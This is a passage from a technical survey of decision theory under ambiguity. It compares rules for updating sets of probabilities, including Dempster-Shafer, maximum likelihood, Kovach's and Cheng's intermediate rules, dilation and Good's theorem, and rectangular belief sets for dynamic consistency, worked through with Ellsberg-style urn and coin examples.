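- If h = m, the bet is worth m·v(A ∪ E′) + (1 − m)·v(A) and its replacement is worth exactly m. This gives the Fagin-Halpern formula.

With ordinary probabilities, h cancels, so m is the same for every h. With a capacity, an agent that wants to ignore the payoff outside E still has to assume one. The conditioning rules differ in which payoff the agent assumes: the best prize, the worst prize, or the value of the bet given E.

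Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, built a family of rules on this idea. The agent fixes an act h once and for all. After learning E, it prefers f to g if it preferred "f on E and h elsewhere" to "g on E and h elsewhere" beforehand. Fixing h as the best prize gives the Dempster-Shafer rule. They consider this choice pessimistic because the agent behaves as if, in learning E, it has just missed the best possible outcome. Fixing h as the worst prize gives the simple ratio, which is optimistic in the same sense. An agent could instead let h be whatever its own plan would have paid outside E. It would then keep its plans but no longer ignore what yellow pays.

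An updating rule that is pessimistic about the news does not necessarily make the agent cautious about the bet. On the urn, an agent using the "pessimistic" rule would pay up to 2/3 for a ticket on black, while one that updates prior by prior would pay nothing.

Gilboa and Schmeidler defined maximum likelihood updating for belief sets, which applies Bayes' rule only to the distributions that gave E the highest probability. They proved that it coincides with the Dempster-Shafer rule when the belief set is the core of a convex capacity, the case that both theories can describe. Chateauneuf, Kast and Lapied (2001), in *Conditioning Capacities and Choquet Integrals*, derived both the simple ratio and the Dempster-Shafer rule from axioms on consistency over time for a pessimistic agent. They interpreted both rules as showing a lack of confidence in the information received.

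The best-prize condition fails for other belief sets, and Cheng gives an example with three states. The belief set contains (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and their mixtures, and the agent learns that the third state did not occur. The equally weighted distribution made that news most likely, so under maximum likelihood updating a bet that pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second is worth 1/2. If the best prize is 1 and the bet also pays it in the third state, the bet is worth 1/2 in advance, because the second distribution is the worst one for it. Replacing the bet with a fixed payment of 1/2 in the first two states, with the same prize in the third, gives an act worth 2/3, so the agent is not indifferent. If the prize in the third state is 2 or more, the equally weighted distribution is the worst one for both acts and the agent is indifferent again. Cheng therefore replaces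 "best" with "good enough", where the threshold depends on the act and the event, and obtains the first axiom that characterises maximum likelihood updating for maxmin agents in general.

### How much dynamic consistency each rule keeps

Prior-by-prior updating keeps the agent consistent when the imagined payoff equals the value of the act given E, and Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, showed that this condition forces it to keep every distribution. Suppose that the agent values f at a sure amount y after learning E. The act that pays f on E and y elsewhere must then be worth y in advance. With y measured in utility, the expected utility of that act under a distribution p is:

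p(E)·E_p[f | E] + (1 − p(E))·y.

This is an average of y and the value of f given E. If even one distribution puts the conditional value below y, its average is also below y for any positive p(E). So the lowest average across all the distributions equals y exactly when the lowest conditional value does. The condition does not depend on how well each distribution predicted E. If some distributions in the set give E a probability of zero, the condition guarantees only that the updated set includes all the Bayesian updates, and the set may include other distributions too.

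Pires grants that it can seem extreme to keep using distributions that gave very little probability to what happened. She still considers the rule the most appropriate for a maxmin agent, because a cautious agent would reject a distribution only if it was sure that the distribution could not be the true one. This is a fair account of the maxmin attitude, but such an agent can never learn from likelihood alone.

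The same condition does not quite fit the Fagin-Halpern formula once E contains three or more states. For example, if 15 of the 30 red balls are starred, an agent told "not yellow" might evaluate a bet that pays 1 on a starred red ball, 0 on a plain red ball and 1/2 on a black ball. Starred and plain red are equally likely under every distribution in the belief set, so the bet's expected value is 1/2 under all of them, and prior-by-prior updating gives 1/2. The Fagin-Halpern capacity gives weight 1/6 to "starred red" and 1/2 to "starred red or black", so the Choquet integral is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. The capacity again fails to record that two probabilities, here those of starred and plain red, move together. Cheng (2021), in *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs*, credits the discrepancy to Mayumi Horie, who noticed it in 2013, and explains that the Fagin-Halpern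 rule enlarges the set of updated distributions until it is again the core of a convex capacity. A Choquet integral can then describe the agent both before and after the news, but the agent is more cautious than its own distributions warrant.

Asano and Kojima keep consequentialism and ask how much dynamic consistency each rule can still satisfy. They define two weaker versions of dynamic consistency, both for acts f and g that have the same outcomes outside E.

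- Upper-constrained dynamic consistency: preferences before and after the news must agree if, wherever f and g differ, neither pays more than the lowest payoff outside E.
- Lower-constrained dynamic consistency: preferences must agree if, wherever f and g differ, neither pays less than the highest payoff outside E.

When yellow pays 1, the bets on red and black differ only if red or black is drawn, and neither bet then pays more than yellow does. An agent that satisfies the upper-constrained version therefore keeps its plan to bet on black. When yellow pays nothing, an agent that satisfies the lower-constrained version keeps its plan to bet on red. Asano and Kojima prove that a Choquet agent that satisfies consequentialism also satisfies the upper-constrained version if and only if it uses the Dempster-Shafer rule, and the lower-constrained version if and only if it uses the simple ratio.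 Each version, together with consequentialism, is equivalent to the matching condition of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

A designer who knows that an agent's plans will mostly earn the best prize outside the announced event can protect those plans with the Dempster-Shafer rule, but the agent will also draw the overconfident conclusion about the sixty balls. If yellow pays 0.7, neither version applies to the bets on red and black, and neither rule offers a guarantee. On the original urn, the agent still plans to bet on black in this case, and the Dempster-Shafer rule happens to preserve the plan. If yellow pays 0.3, the agent plans to bet on red, and the same rule breaks the plan.

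### Rules between the extremes

Prior-by-prior updating keeps distributions however badly they predicted the observed event, while maximum likelihood updating keeps only those that predicted it best. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, illustrates the drawbacks of both rules through the example of a saver who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that it is not growing. The experts had given this event probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. She still trusts the first expert as much as the others under prior-by-prior updating, but listens only to the third under maximum likelihood updating, although the second did almost as well.

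Kovach's rule keeps a distribution if its probability for E is at least ρ times the highest probability for E in the set. The rule is prior-by-prior updating when ρ = 0 and maximum likelihood updating when ρ = 1. With ρ = 1/2, the saver drops the first expert's forecast and keeps the other two.

Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule shrinks the whole belief set C towards C*, the set of members that gave E the highest probability, instead of cutting part of C off. The agent updates the set αC* + (1 − α)C, which contains every mixture of a member of C* with weight α and a member of C with weight 1 − α. Again, α = 0 and α = 1 give the two extremes, updating all of C and updating only C*.

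On the urn, Kovach's rule keeps every λ ≥ ρ − 1/3, and Cheng's keeps every λ ≥ 2α/3. Because the belief set is a line segment with its most likely member at one end, the two rules keep the same values of λ when ρ = 1/3 + 2α/3. The lowest probability of red then stays at 1/3, and the lowest probability of black is 2α/(1 + 2α).

| ρ (Kovach) | α (Cheng) | Red | Black | Bet after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
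| 1/3 or less | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | Red |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Either |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Black |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Black |

Intermediate values of ρ remove the overconfidence, since the agent with ρ = 2/3 still allows for anything from 30 to 60 black balls. The reversal remains because neither rule depends on what yellow would have paid. At the switching point, the agent is indifferent between the colours, although it had a strict preference in both plans.

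The two rules give different results on richer belief sets. Kovach describes an urn with red, blue and yellow balls and a belief set made up of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) and their mixtures. The three distributions assign "not yellow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. After the agent is told that the ball is not yellow, red and blue are each worth 1/4 under prior-by-prior updating and 1/2 under maximum likelihood updating, so the agent is indifferent between them under either rule. With the intermediate value ρ = 1/2, Kovach's rule drops the distributions near the third one, which makes red worth 0.30 while blue is still worth 0.25, so the agent bets on red. Before the announcement, it had planned to bet on blue, which was worth 0.2 against 0.1 for red, assuming yellow pays nothing. Kovach regards such a reversal as reasonable, because the agent has learned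 something about which distributions to trust.

Cheng's rule with α = 0.1 also makes red worth 0.30, but it raises blue to 0.28 because it shrinks the set from all sides. It drops the second distribution, which gave the evidence a probability of 0.8, but keeps a mixture of the first and third that gave the evidence only 0.45. This violates one of Kovach's axioms, which requires an agent that keeps a distribution to keep any other that made the evidence more likely. That seems a basic requirement for a rule that discards hypotheses because they predicted badly. Cheng's rule is better understood as reducing the agent's doubt by a fixed proportion.

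Both rules keep some connection between plans and later choices. Kovach requires that if the agent prefers f on E and a sure amount x elsewhere to x everywhere, it must still prefer f to x after learning E. The reverse need not hold. Cheng allows the conditions of Pires and of Gilboa and Schmeidler to fail in opposite directions. With α = 1/4, the agent values a bet on black at 1/3 after learning "not yellow". If yellow also pays 1/3, the bet is worth only 2/9 in advance, below the 1/3 that Pires's condition requires. If yellow pays 1, the bet is worth 2/3 in advance, above the 1/3 that Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition requires. Weighting these two advance values by 3/4 and 1/4 gives 1/3, so α measures how far the agent leans towards each condition.

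Another drawback of discarding distributions is that the order of the news can affect the result. Suppose one distribution gives yellow a probability of 0.1 and green 0.4, and another gives yellow 0.4 and green 0.1. A maximum likelihood updater that learns "not yellow" and then "not green" keeps the first distribution. If the order is reversed, it keeps the second. Kovach shows that his rule can have the same primacy effect, and that only its prior-by-prior case always avoids it.

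The choice of rule can also overturn results in applied economics, where most models assume prior-by-prior updating. Cheng re-examines a model in which a sender influences a receiver's decision by leaving it ambiguous how the signals are produced. The sender does better than it could with known odds, but in the example Cheng studies, it does worse if the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood. Cheng then constructs a scheme in which every possible signalling device sends each signal with the same overall probability. The receiver therefore can't use likelihood to discard any device, and the sender keeps its gain for every value of α.

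### Beliefs held with more and less confidence

A venture capitalist who knows nothing about a new drug may leave open every cure rate from 0 to 1. In a trial, 75 of 100 patients recover. Each hypothesis is a fixed cure rate for independent patients, so Bayes' rule does not change its prediction for the next patient. Prior-by-prior updating therefore leaves every rate from 0 to 1 open, while maximum likelihood updating keeps only 0.75. A threshold rule with ρ = 0.15 does better here, keeping rates from about 0.66 to 0.83.

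Hill (2021), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, uses a case of this kind to criticise the two extreme rules, and adds another case in which relative thresholds also fail. An investor holds a single precise model of the stock market, and the market then does something that was almost impossible under that model. Kovach's rule compares each distribution with the best one in the set. Because the investor's set contains only one distribution, it passes however badly it predicted, and the investor keeps the model.

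Hill replaces the belief set with a nested family of belief sets. Smaller sets represent more precise beliefs, which the agent holds with less confidence. The agent uses a larger set when more is at stake. After learning E, it keeps the distributions in each set that gave E a probability above an absolute threshold, which is stricter for smaller sets. If no distribution in a set meets the threshold, the agent drops that set and uses what remains of the larger ones.

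In Hill's example, an investor has one model with one set of parameter values at the lowest level, several models with those same parameter values at the middle level, and several models with several sets of parameter values at the top. The thresholds for the three levels are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. A market crash rules out the single model. The investor keeps the parameter values, in which he had more confidence, but now leaves open which model is right. His beliefs have become less precise. None of the other rules allows this when the agent starts from a single distribution.

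The rule needs a lot of input from whoever specifies the agent: a ranking of belief sets, a threshold for each, and a measure of the stakes in every decision. It also preserves only some of the advance preferences. Hill's main axiom concerns comparisons between sure amounts and acts that pay the same sure amount outside E. If the agent keeps all its advance preferences of this kind after the news at one level of stakes, it must keep them at every higher level. At lower levels, it may give them up. Hill also assumes consequentialism, so an agent that makes the usual choices on the urn will still reverse one of its two plans after "not yellow", however it has ranked its beliefs.

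## Dilation: when any answer makes a coin toss less certain

In the urn example, the colours were uncertain from the start, and only one of the two announcements upset the agent's plan. An agent can also start with an exact probability and end up with a range of probabilities whichever answer it hears.

Someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent learns only whether the two results match.

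| Fair coin | Second coin | Probability | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | θ/2 | Match |
| Heads | Tails | (1 − θ)/2 | No match |
| Tails | Heads | θ/2 | No match |
| Tails | Tails | (1 − θ)/2 | Match |

Whatever θ is, the fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, and the coins match with probability θ/2 + (1 − θ)/2 = 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives

p(heads | match) = (θ/2) / (1/2) = θ and p(heads | no match) = ((1 − θ)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − θ,

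where "heads" refers to the fair coin. Prior-by-prior updating keeps every θ, so the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, after either announcement. Statisticians call this dilation: the range of probabilities for an event widens whichever answer to a question the agent learns. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, trace the observation to the statistician I. J. Good in 1974. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in depth in 1993.

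Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the announcement, a maxmin agent will pay up to 1/2 for it. After either announcement, the agent will pay nothing for the ticket, because heads might be impossible, and will issue one only for a price of 1, because heads might be certain. If it already owns the ticket, it will sell it for any positive sum. A dealer can therefore sell the agent the ticket for 0.45 beforehand and buy it back for 0.05 after either announcement, so the agent loses 0.40 for certain.

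Rules that discard distributions for predicting badly don't prevent dilation here, because every θ gave "match" a probability of 1/2. Maximum likelihood updating therefore keeps all the distributions, and Kovach's threshold and Cheng's shrinking remove none. The Dempster-Shafer and simple ratio formulas, applied to the lowest probabilities in this belief set, also give heads and tails a weight of 0 each.

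Likelihood does make a difference if the agent also doesn't know whether the two outcomes are linked. Gong and Meng discuss a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler. A witness who saw both says the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. The agent knows nothing about the fighters or about any connection between the fight and the coin. Prior-by-prior updating again widens the probability of heads to the whole range from 0 to 1. The Dempster-Shafer rule leaves it at 1/2, because it keeps only the distributions under which the coin and fight always agree. But it also narrows the boxer's probability of winning from that whole range to exactly 1/2, and it would do the same if the witness had reported the opposite. Gong and Meng find this just as unsettling as dilation. If every possible report rules out the same probabilities, the agent could have ruled them out before hearing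 any report.

They add that the witness might mean one of two things. If the results merely happened to coincide, the wide range seems right. If the toss somehow decided the fight, the fight had the same even odds as the toss, so 1/2 is right for both.

### When an announcement dilates

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's conditions concern the correlation between the event of interest, A, and the event announced, B. The two are positively correlated under a distribution p if p(A ∩ B) > p(A)·p(B). Learning B then raises the probability of A, and learning not-B lowers it. A negative correlation reverses these effects.

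- **Necessary condition:** if the announcement strictly widens the range for A at both ends, then every distribution that gives A its lowest probability after B makes A and B negatively correlated, and every distribution that gives A its highest probability after B makes them positively correlated. The same holds with not-B in place of B.
- **Sufficient condition:** among the distributions that give A its lowest probability beforehand, some make A and B positively correlated and some negatively, and the same is true of those that give A its highest probability.

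The sufficient condition works because, under a distribution that already gives A its minimum probability, learning B lowers that probability further if A and B are negatively correlated, and learning not-B lowers it further if they are positively correlated. The necessary condition implies that a convex belief set prone to dilation contains a distribution under which A and B are independent, between those with negative and positive correlations.

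When A starts with an exact probability, both conditions reduce to the requirement that the belief set contain both positive and negative correlations between A and B. For heads and "match", p(A ∩ B) is θ/2 and p(A)·p(B) is 1/4, so the correlation is positive when θ is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. Although the two coins are independent, heads and "match" are independent only if the second coin is fair.

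Suppose the agent knows that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Heads then has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 after "match", and between 0.1 and 0.4 after "no match". The agent's probabilities have become inexact, but it has learned whether heads is more or less likely than tails, so this is not dilation. If θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 after either announcement. The dilation is mild, but the agent still can't tell whether the announcement favors heads or tails.

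General characterisations of dilation have been harder to get right. Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* refutes several that Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler published in 2014 and 2015. A later attempt, *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, acknowledges Nielsen and Stewart for an example.

### Good's theorem and the step that fails

Good had proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected value. Let a* be the agent's best act without further information, and let z be the answer that it can hear before choosing. After each z, the agent picks the best act given z, which is at least as good as a*:

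max over a of E[u(a) | z] ≥ E[u(a*) | z].

Now average both sides over the answers, weighting each by its probability:

Σ p(z) · max over a of E[u(a) | z] ≥ Σ p(z) · E[u(a*) | z] = E[u(a*)].

The left side is the value of choosing after the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The proof assumes that the agent updates by conditioning and that the evidence is certain, although *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the result to some uncertain evidence, in the form of likelihood ratios.

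Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this theorem. For a maxmin agent, the inequality after each answer still holds, but the last equality fails. The ticket on heads was worth 1/2 beforehand, but its lowest expected value is 0 after "match" (at θ = 0) and 0 after "no match" (at θ = 1), so the average is 0. No single coin has both biases, and under any one θ the two values are θ and 1 − θ, which average to 1/2 as the theorem requires. Gong and Meng call this overfitting, because the update uses a different worst distribution for each answer and the two contradict each other.

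Suppose the agent can choose between the ticket and a sure 0.4. It takes the ticket if it chooses now, but takes the 0.4 if it waits for the announcement. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the announcement, as it would in the urn example.

Committing to a policy in advance removes the loss here too. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information for a maxmin agent as the lowest expected value of its best policy with the information, minus the lowest expected value of its best fixed act. With no restriction on policies, this difference is never negative. The policy "take the ticket whatever the announcement" is still worth 1/2, so the announcement is worthless rather than harmful.

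Perfect information cannot hurt the agent, even without commitment. Iskandar shows that when the agent learns the whole state, the best act in each state is the same under every distribution. Dilation can occur only when an answer leaves part of the state unknown. If the agent sees how both coins landed, it takes the ticket on heads and the 0.4 on tails. That policy has an expected value of 0.7 for every θ, and the agent has no reason to abandon it later.

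*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022), by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, accepts that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs, and prefers decision theories that permit avoiding free evidence to those that require avoiding it. One permissive rule allows any act that is best under at least one distribution. After "match", the ticket is best for θ above 0.4 and the sure sum is best for θ below 0.4, so the agent may take either. The rule then permits the agent to listen, but does not guarantee that it will choose well afterwards.

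In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) looks for another sense in which such agents value evidence. He proves that, under a regularity condition, an agent with a belief set defers, in a sense he calls S-Trust, to the opinions it would have after updating on the true answer. S-Trust is a weaker requirement than never paying to avoid learning the answer.

### Coherent prices and later choices

Peter Walley's 1991 theory offers a defence of prior-by-prior updating. Walley interprets the lowest probability of an event as the highest price the agent will pay for a ticket on it, and the highest probability as the lowest price at which the agent will issue one. The agent need not trade at prices between the two. Coherence requires, among other things, that no combination of bets the agent accepts can guarantee a loss.

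Conditional probabilities are prices for called-off bets, which the agent agrees to now and which take effect only if some event E occurs. Walley's generalised Bayes rule sets the buying price m for a ticket X given E so that

the lowest expected value of (X − m if E occurs, 0 otherwise) = 0.

If every distribution in the set gives E a positive probability, this is prior-by-prior updating, and the equation is Pires's condition with m subtracted from both sides. The expected value for the ticket on heads given "match" is (θ − m)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, so m = 0. The same calculation for issuing the ticket gives a price of 1.

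Gong and Meng analyse a puzzle about three prisoners that shows what the rule prevents. One of the prisoners, A, B and C, has been chosen at random for parole, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of B and C who will die. If A is the one getting parole, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let δ be the probability that he would name B in that case. If he names B, A's chance of parole is δ/(1 + δ).

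| Rule | A's chance before | After the guard names B | After the guard names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Simple ratio | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

An agent using the Dempster-Shafer rule would sell a ticket on A's parole for 0.40 and buy it back for 0.45 after the guard names either B or C, for a certain loss of 0.05. The rule assumes δ = 1 if the guard names B and δ = 0 if he names C, but δ can't have both values. An agent using the simple ratio would buy the ticket at 0.30 and later sell it for next to nothing.

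Gong and Meng prove that prior-by-prior updating never moves the whole range of probabilities for A above the old range after every answer, or below it after every answer. Under any one distribution in the set, the probability of A beforehand is an average of its probabilities after each answer, so after at least one answer it is no higher than before. The rule keeps that distribution in the set, so after that answer the new lowest probability can't exceed the old highest. By the same reasoning, after at least one answer the new highest probability can't be less than the old lowest. In the prisoners' case, the rule dilates instead, and the agent won't trade at prices between 0 and 1/2.

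Yet the maxmin agent that bought the ticket on heads at 0.45 and sold it at 0.05 used this same rule and lost 0.40 for certain. Walley's prices never committed it to that sale. After "match", selling at 0.05 is a bet with an expected value of 0.05 − θ, which could be as low as −0.95, so a coherent agent need not accept it. The maxmin agent instead compares final positions, and it sells because keeping the ticket could bring in nothing while selling it brings in 0.05. Coherence restricts the bets an agent is willing to make on its beliefs, but it doesn't determine how to choose between two options when neither is better under every distribution.

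An agent commits to a called-off bet now but makes its choice later, after hearing "match", and a theory of present commitments does not automatically govern that later choice. In *Probability and time* (2013), Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda asked when present and future commitments are consistent with each other. They found that an agent with imprecise beliefs must update by conditioning only if it settles its future commitments at the same time as its present beliefs. If it settles them later, several different future beliefs can be consistent with its present ones.

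### Whether dilation is a defect

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation discredits imprecise beliefs. In his puzzle, a friend knows whether some claim is true, and the agent has no idea. The friend paints over a fair coin so that the agent can't tell which side is heads, then writes the true statement on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, choosing between the claim and its denial. The coin lands with the claim showing, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. The agent's probability for heads, which was 1/2, becomes a range as wide as its range for the claim. The same would happen if the denial came up. White thinks the agent should still give heads a probability of 1/2.

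Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle strengthens White's argument. Under this principle, an agent that knows what it will rationally believe later should believe it already. The agent knows that its range for heads will run from 0 to 1, so it should adopt that range now, even though it knows the coin is fair. James Joyce replied in 2010 that the range is only part of a belief. In the two-coin version, an agent told "match" believes that heads is exactly as likely as heads on the second coin, while an agent told "no match" believes that it is exactly as likely as tails on the second coin. The agent does not know in advance which of these beliefs it will hold, so Reflection does not require it to adopt either one now. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, is not satisfied with this reply and argues that defenders of imprecise beliefs must either find a compelling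 reason to reject Reflection or accept exact probabilities in White's case.

Joyce's distinction matters when the agent can combine bets. After "match", a ticket on heads and a ticket on the second coin landing tails are together certain to pay 1. After "no match", the pair certain to pay 1 is a ticket on heads and a ticket on the second coin landing heads. But if the only ticket on offer is the one on heads, the agent treats it the same way after either answer, and the distinction does not stop the agent from selling it for 0.05.

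The wide range is easier to accept in other settings. Gong and Meng describe a trial in which a fair draw assigns treatments I and II to two patients, Oreta and Tang. Before the draw, the chance that Oreta improves more is 1/2 by symmetry. Once the agent learns that Tang has treatment I, the chance could be anything, because nobody knows which treatment is better. The 1/2 reflected only the fairness of the draw. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) reverses the coin example. The chance of a match starts at 1/2 and becomes θ if the agent sees the fair coin land heads. This hardly seems paradoxical, since a match now depends entirely on a coin the agent knows nothing about, yet it follows from the same four probabilities.

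One could still attribute dilation to the updating rule. Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, show that conditioning is harder to justify for sets of distributions than for a single distribution. Van Fraassen had derived it for a single distribution from two axioms, that the evidence gets probability 1 after the update and that how one describes the possibilities makes no difference. Grove and Halpern list seven rules for sets that satisfy both. To single out conditioning, they need seven postulates, including that the order of the news is irrelevant and that the agent updates each distribution separately. They concede that another postulate, which limits how far an update can spread or raise probabilities, is quite strong, and they expect other rules, such as maximum likelihood, to suit some circumstances.

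This removes a reason to think prior-by-prior updating is compulsory, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two coins. Five of the seven rules leave the probability of heads anywhere from 0 to 1, and the other two leave no distribution. One of those two, "constraining", keeps only distributions that already gave the evidence probability 1, and none gave a match probability 1.

*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as a reason to study rules that narrow the range instead. Such rules raise Gong and Meng's question of why the agent hadn't narrowed it already. The model in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* adds confidence levels above the belief set. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but the beliefs implied by the highest level effectively avoid it, though part of this result rests on a conjecture. In *Uncertainty, learning,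 and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider both changing the rule and allowing only belief sets that cannot dilate. For the coins, restricting the belief sets would mean assuming that the second coin is fair or knowing which way it is biased, and the agent has no evidence for either.

Adam Elga's objection, also from 2010, concerns choices. A bookmaker offers two bets in succession, and the agent knows both are coming. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the opposite, so taking both guarantees $5. Before the announcement about the coins, each bet has an expected value of $2.50. Afterward, each bet's expected value could be as low as −$10, and an agent that judges them separately turns both down. Elga argues that no satisfactory decision rule for imprecise beliefs prevents this.

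A maxmin agent that looks ahead takes both bets. Once it holds the first, adding the second raises its lowest expected total from −$10 to $5, and it can foresee this when it is offered the first. The objection is stronger against permissive rules. At each offer, some values of θ favour accepting and others favour refusing, so an agent may refuse both bets without breaking any rule. Bradley and Steele reply that Elga demands too much of rationality. That may be a fair answer about people, but a rule that only permits the better choice can't give a designer a guarantee that the agent will make it.

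Gong and Meng think how worrying dilation is depends on what the probabilities are used for. If the range is an estimate of some true probability, evidence that is sure to widen it defeats the purpose of collecting evidence. If the ends of the range are betting prices, dilation is much less worrying, because a wider range only makes the agent decline bets it might otherwise have made. This second point assumes that the agent can decline to bet. An agent that already owns the ticket on heads must either keep it or sell it, and under the maxmin rule it would sell for almost nothing.

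## Rectangular belief sets and robust Markov decision processes

If the maxmin agent had initially valued the ticket on heads at almost nothing, it would not have bought the ticket and would have had no plan to abandon later. A designer can achieve this by enlarging the agent's belief set in advance until it contains every worst case the agent might consider after an announcement.

### Beliefs built one step at a time

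Suppose the agent will learn which one of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred. A distribution p then has two parts: the probabilities of the announcements, and a conditional distribution after each announcement. Under p, the expected value of a bet f is

E_p[f] = Σ p(Eᵢ) · E_p[f | Eᵢ].

A belief set C is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the announcements with a conditional distribution after each announcement, each taken from any member of C. If several announcements follow one another, this must hold at every step.

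With such a set, the agent can look for the worst announcement probabilities and the worst conditional distributions separately. Let Vᵢ(f) be the lowest value of E_p[f | Eᵢ] over all p in C. Then

the lowest E_p[f] over p in C = the lowest Σ q(Eᵢ) · Vᵢ(f) over q in C.

Vᵢ(f) is the value of f to a maxmin agent that has heard Eᵢ and updated prior by prior. The value of a bet before the announcement therefore depends only on its values after each possible announcement, and it rises whenever one of them rises, provided every distribution in C gives every announcement a positive probability. If two bets differ only when E₁ occurs, the agent prefers beforehand whichever one it will prefer after hearing E₁. If C is not rectangular, the left side can be higher than the right, because different announcements can have different worst distributions and C need not contain a single distribution that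 combines them.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They fix the order in which information arrives and assume that the agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point, ignores branches that it knows it has left, and ranks lotteries with known odds in the same way throughout. Such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its belief set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. Its value at time t is then

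Vₜ = the lowest expected value of u(cₜ) + β·Vₜ₊₁,

where cₜ is what it consumes at time t, β is a discount factor, and the minimum runs only over its beliefs about the next step. In the journal version, Epstein and Schneider (2003) set this beside the familiar case of an expected-utility agent, which is dynamically consistent exactly when it uses Bayes' rule.

The theorem is compatible with the proof that an agent must hold ordinary probabilities if it satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency on every event, because Epstein and Schneider require the two principles only on the events the agent will learn about, in the order it will learn about them. Within those limits, a modeller can choose any range of beliefs about each next step, and each choice determines exactly one rectangular set.

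### What consistency costs on the urn

For an urn with anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, the probability t of "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the probability r of red given "not yellow". In the original belief set the two move in opposite directions, and their product, the probability of red, is always 1/3. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one lets them vary separately. It consists of every distribution with

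red = t·r, black = t·(1 − r), yellow = 1 − t, where t and r each lie between 1/3 and 1.

The probability of red now ranges from 1/9 to 1. The lower bound combines t from the urn with no black balls and r from the urn with 60 black balls, which gives the same probabilities as an urn with 10 red, 20 black and 60 yellow balls. The upper bound corresponds to an urn with 90 red balls.

| Bet | Lowest expected value, original set | Lowest expected value, rectangular set |
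|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

"Black or yellow" is worth 1 − t·r, which falls to 0 when t and r are both 1. "Red or yellow" is worth 1 − t·(1 − r), which has a minimum of 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red whether yellow pays 1 or nothing, and after "not yellow" it does bet on red. Its preference no longer reverses, and it no longer accepts the dealer's first exchange, because it has stopped using the one fact it had about the urn, that exactly 30 balls are red.

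Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, use this enlargement to compare a bet on red with a bet on "black or yellow". The first wins on 30 balls and the second on 60, so neither involves any ambiguity. But with the rectangular set, the agent values the bet on red at 1/9 and the other at 0, so it chooses red. Bastianello and colleagues regard this as a proper response to the extra ambiguity that the intermediate announcement creates. The response is strange, because the agent would win twice as often by betting on "black or yellow" and ignoring the announcement. They quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who drew the opposite lesson from such cases and found dynamic consistency compelling only for acts that ambiguity does not affect.

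Bastianello and colleagues compare the belief set to a board of experts, such as climate scientists advising a government. If all the experts favour one policy, the government adopts it. If they disagree, it judges each policy by the most pessimistic expert's assessment of that policy. To prevent later regret, the board adds experts who each combine one member's probabilities for the announcements with other members' opinions about what follows. The rectangular set is the largest board whose members stay within the original ranges of probabilities for the announcements and the original conditional beliefs after each one. In the urn example, one of the new experts is certain that the ball is red, which every original expert would have called false.

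The loss is smaller when the agent starts with less ambiguity. In Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn, the agent knows that between 15 and 45 balls are black. Making that belief set rectangular lowers the minimum probability of "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 4/9 and leaves that of "red or yellow" at 1/2, so the usual choice is still reversed. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic here. They attribute the problem to bets that do not depend on the next announcement alone, because an agent can have firm views about "black or yellow" that it cannot express as views about whether it will hear "yellow".

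They also separate the set of laws that an agent thinks possible from the enlarged set it uses to make decisions, which already contains the results of reasoning backwards from the end. This answers the objection that nobody believes in an urn with 90 red balls. It also means the enlarged set no longer describes what the agent knows.

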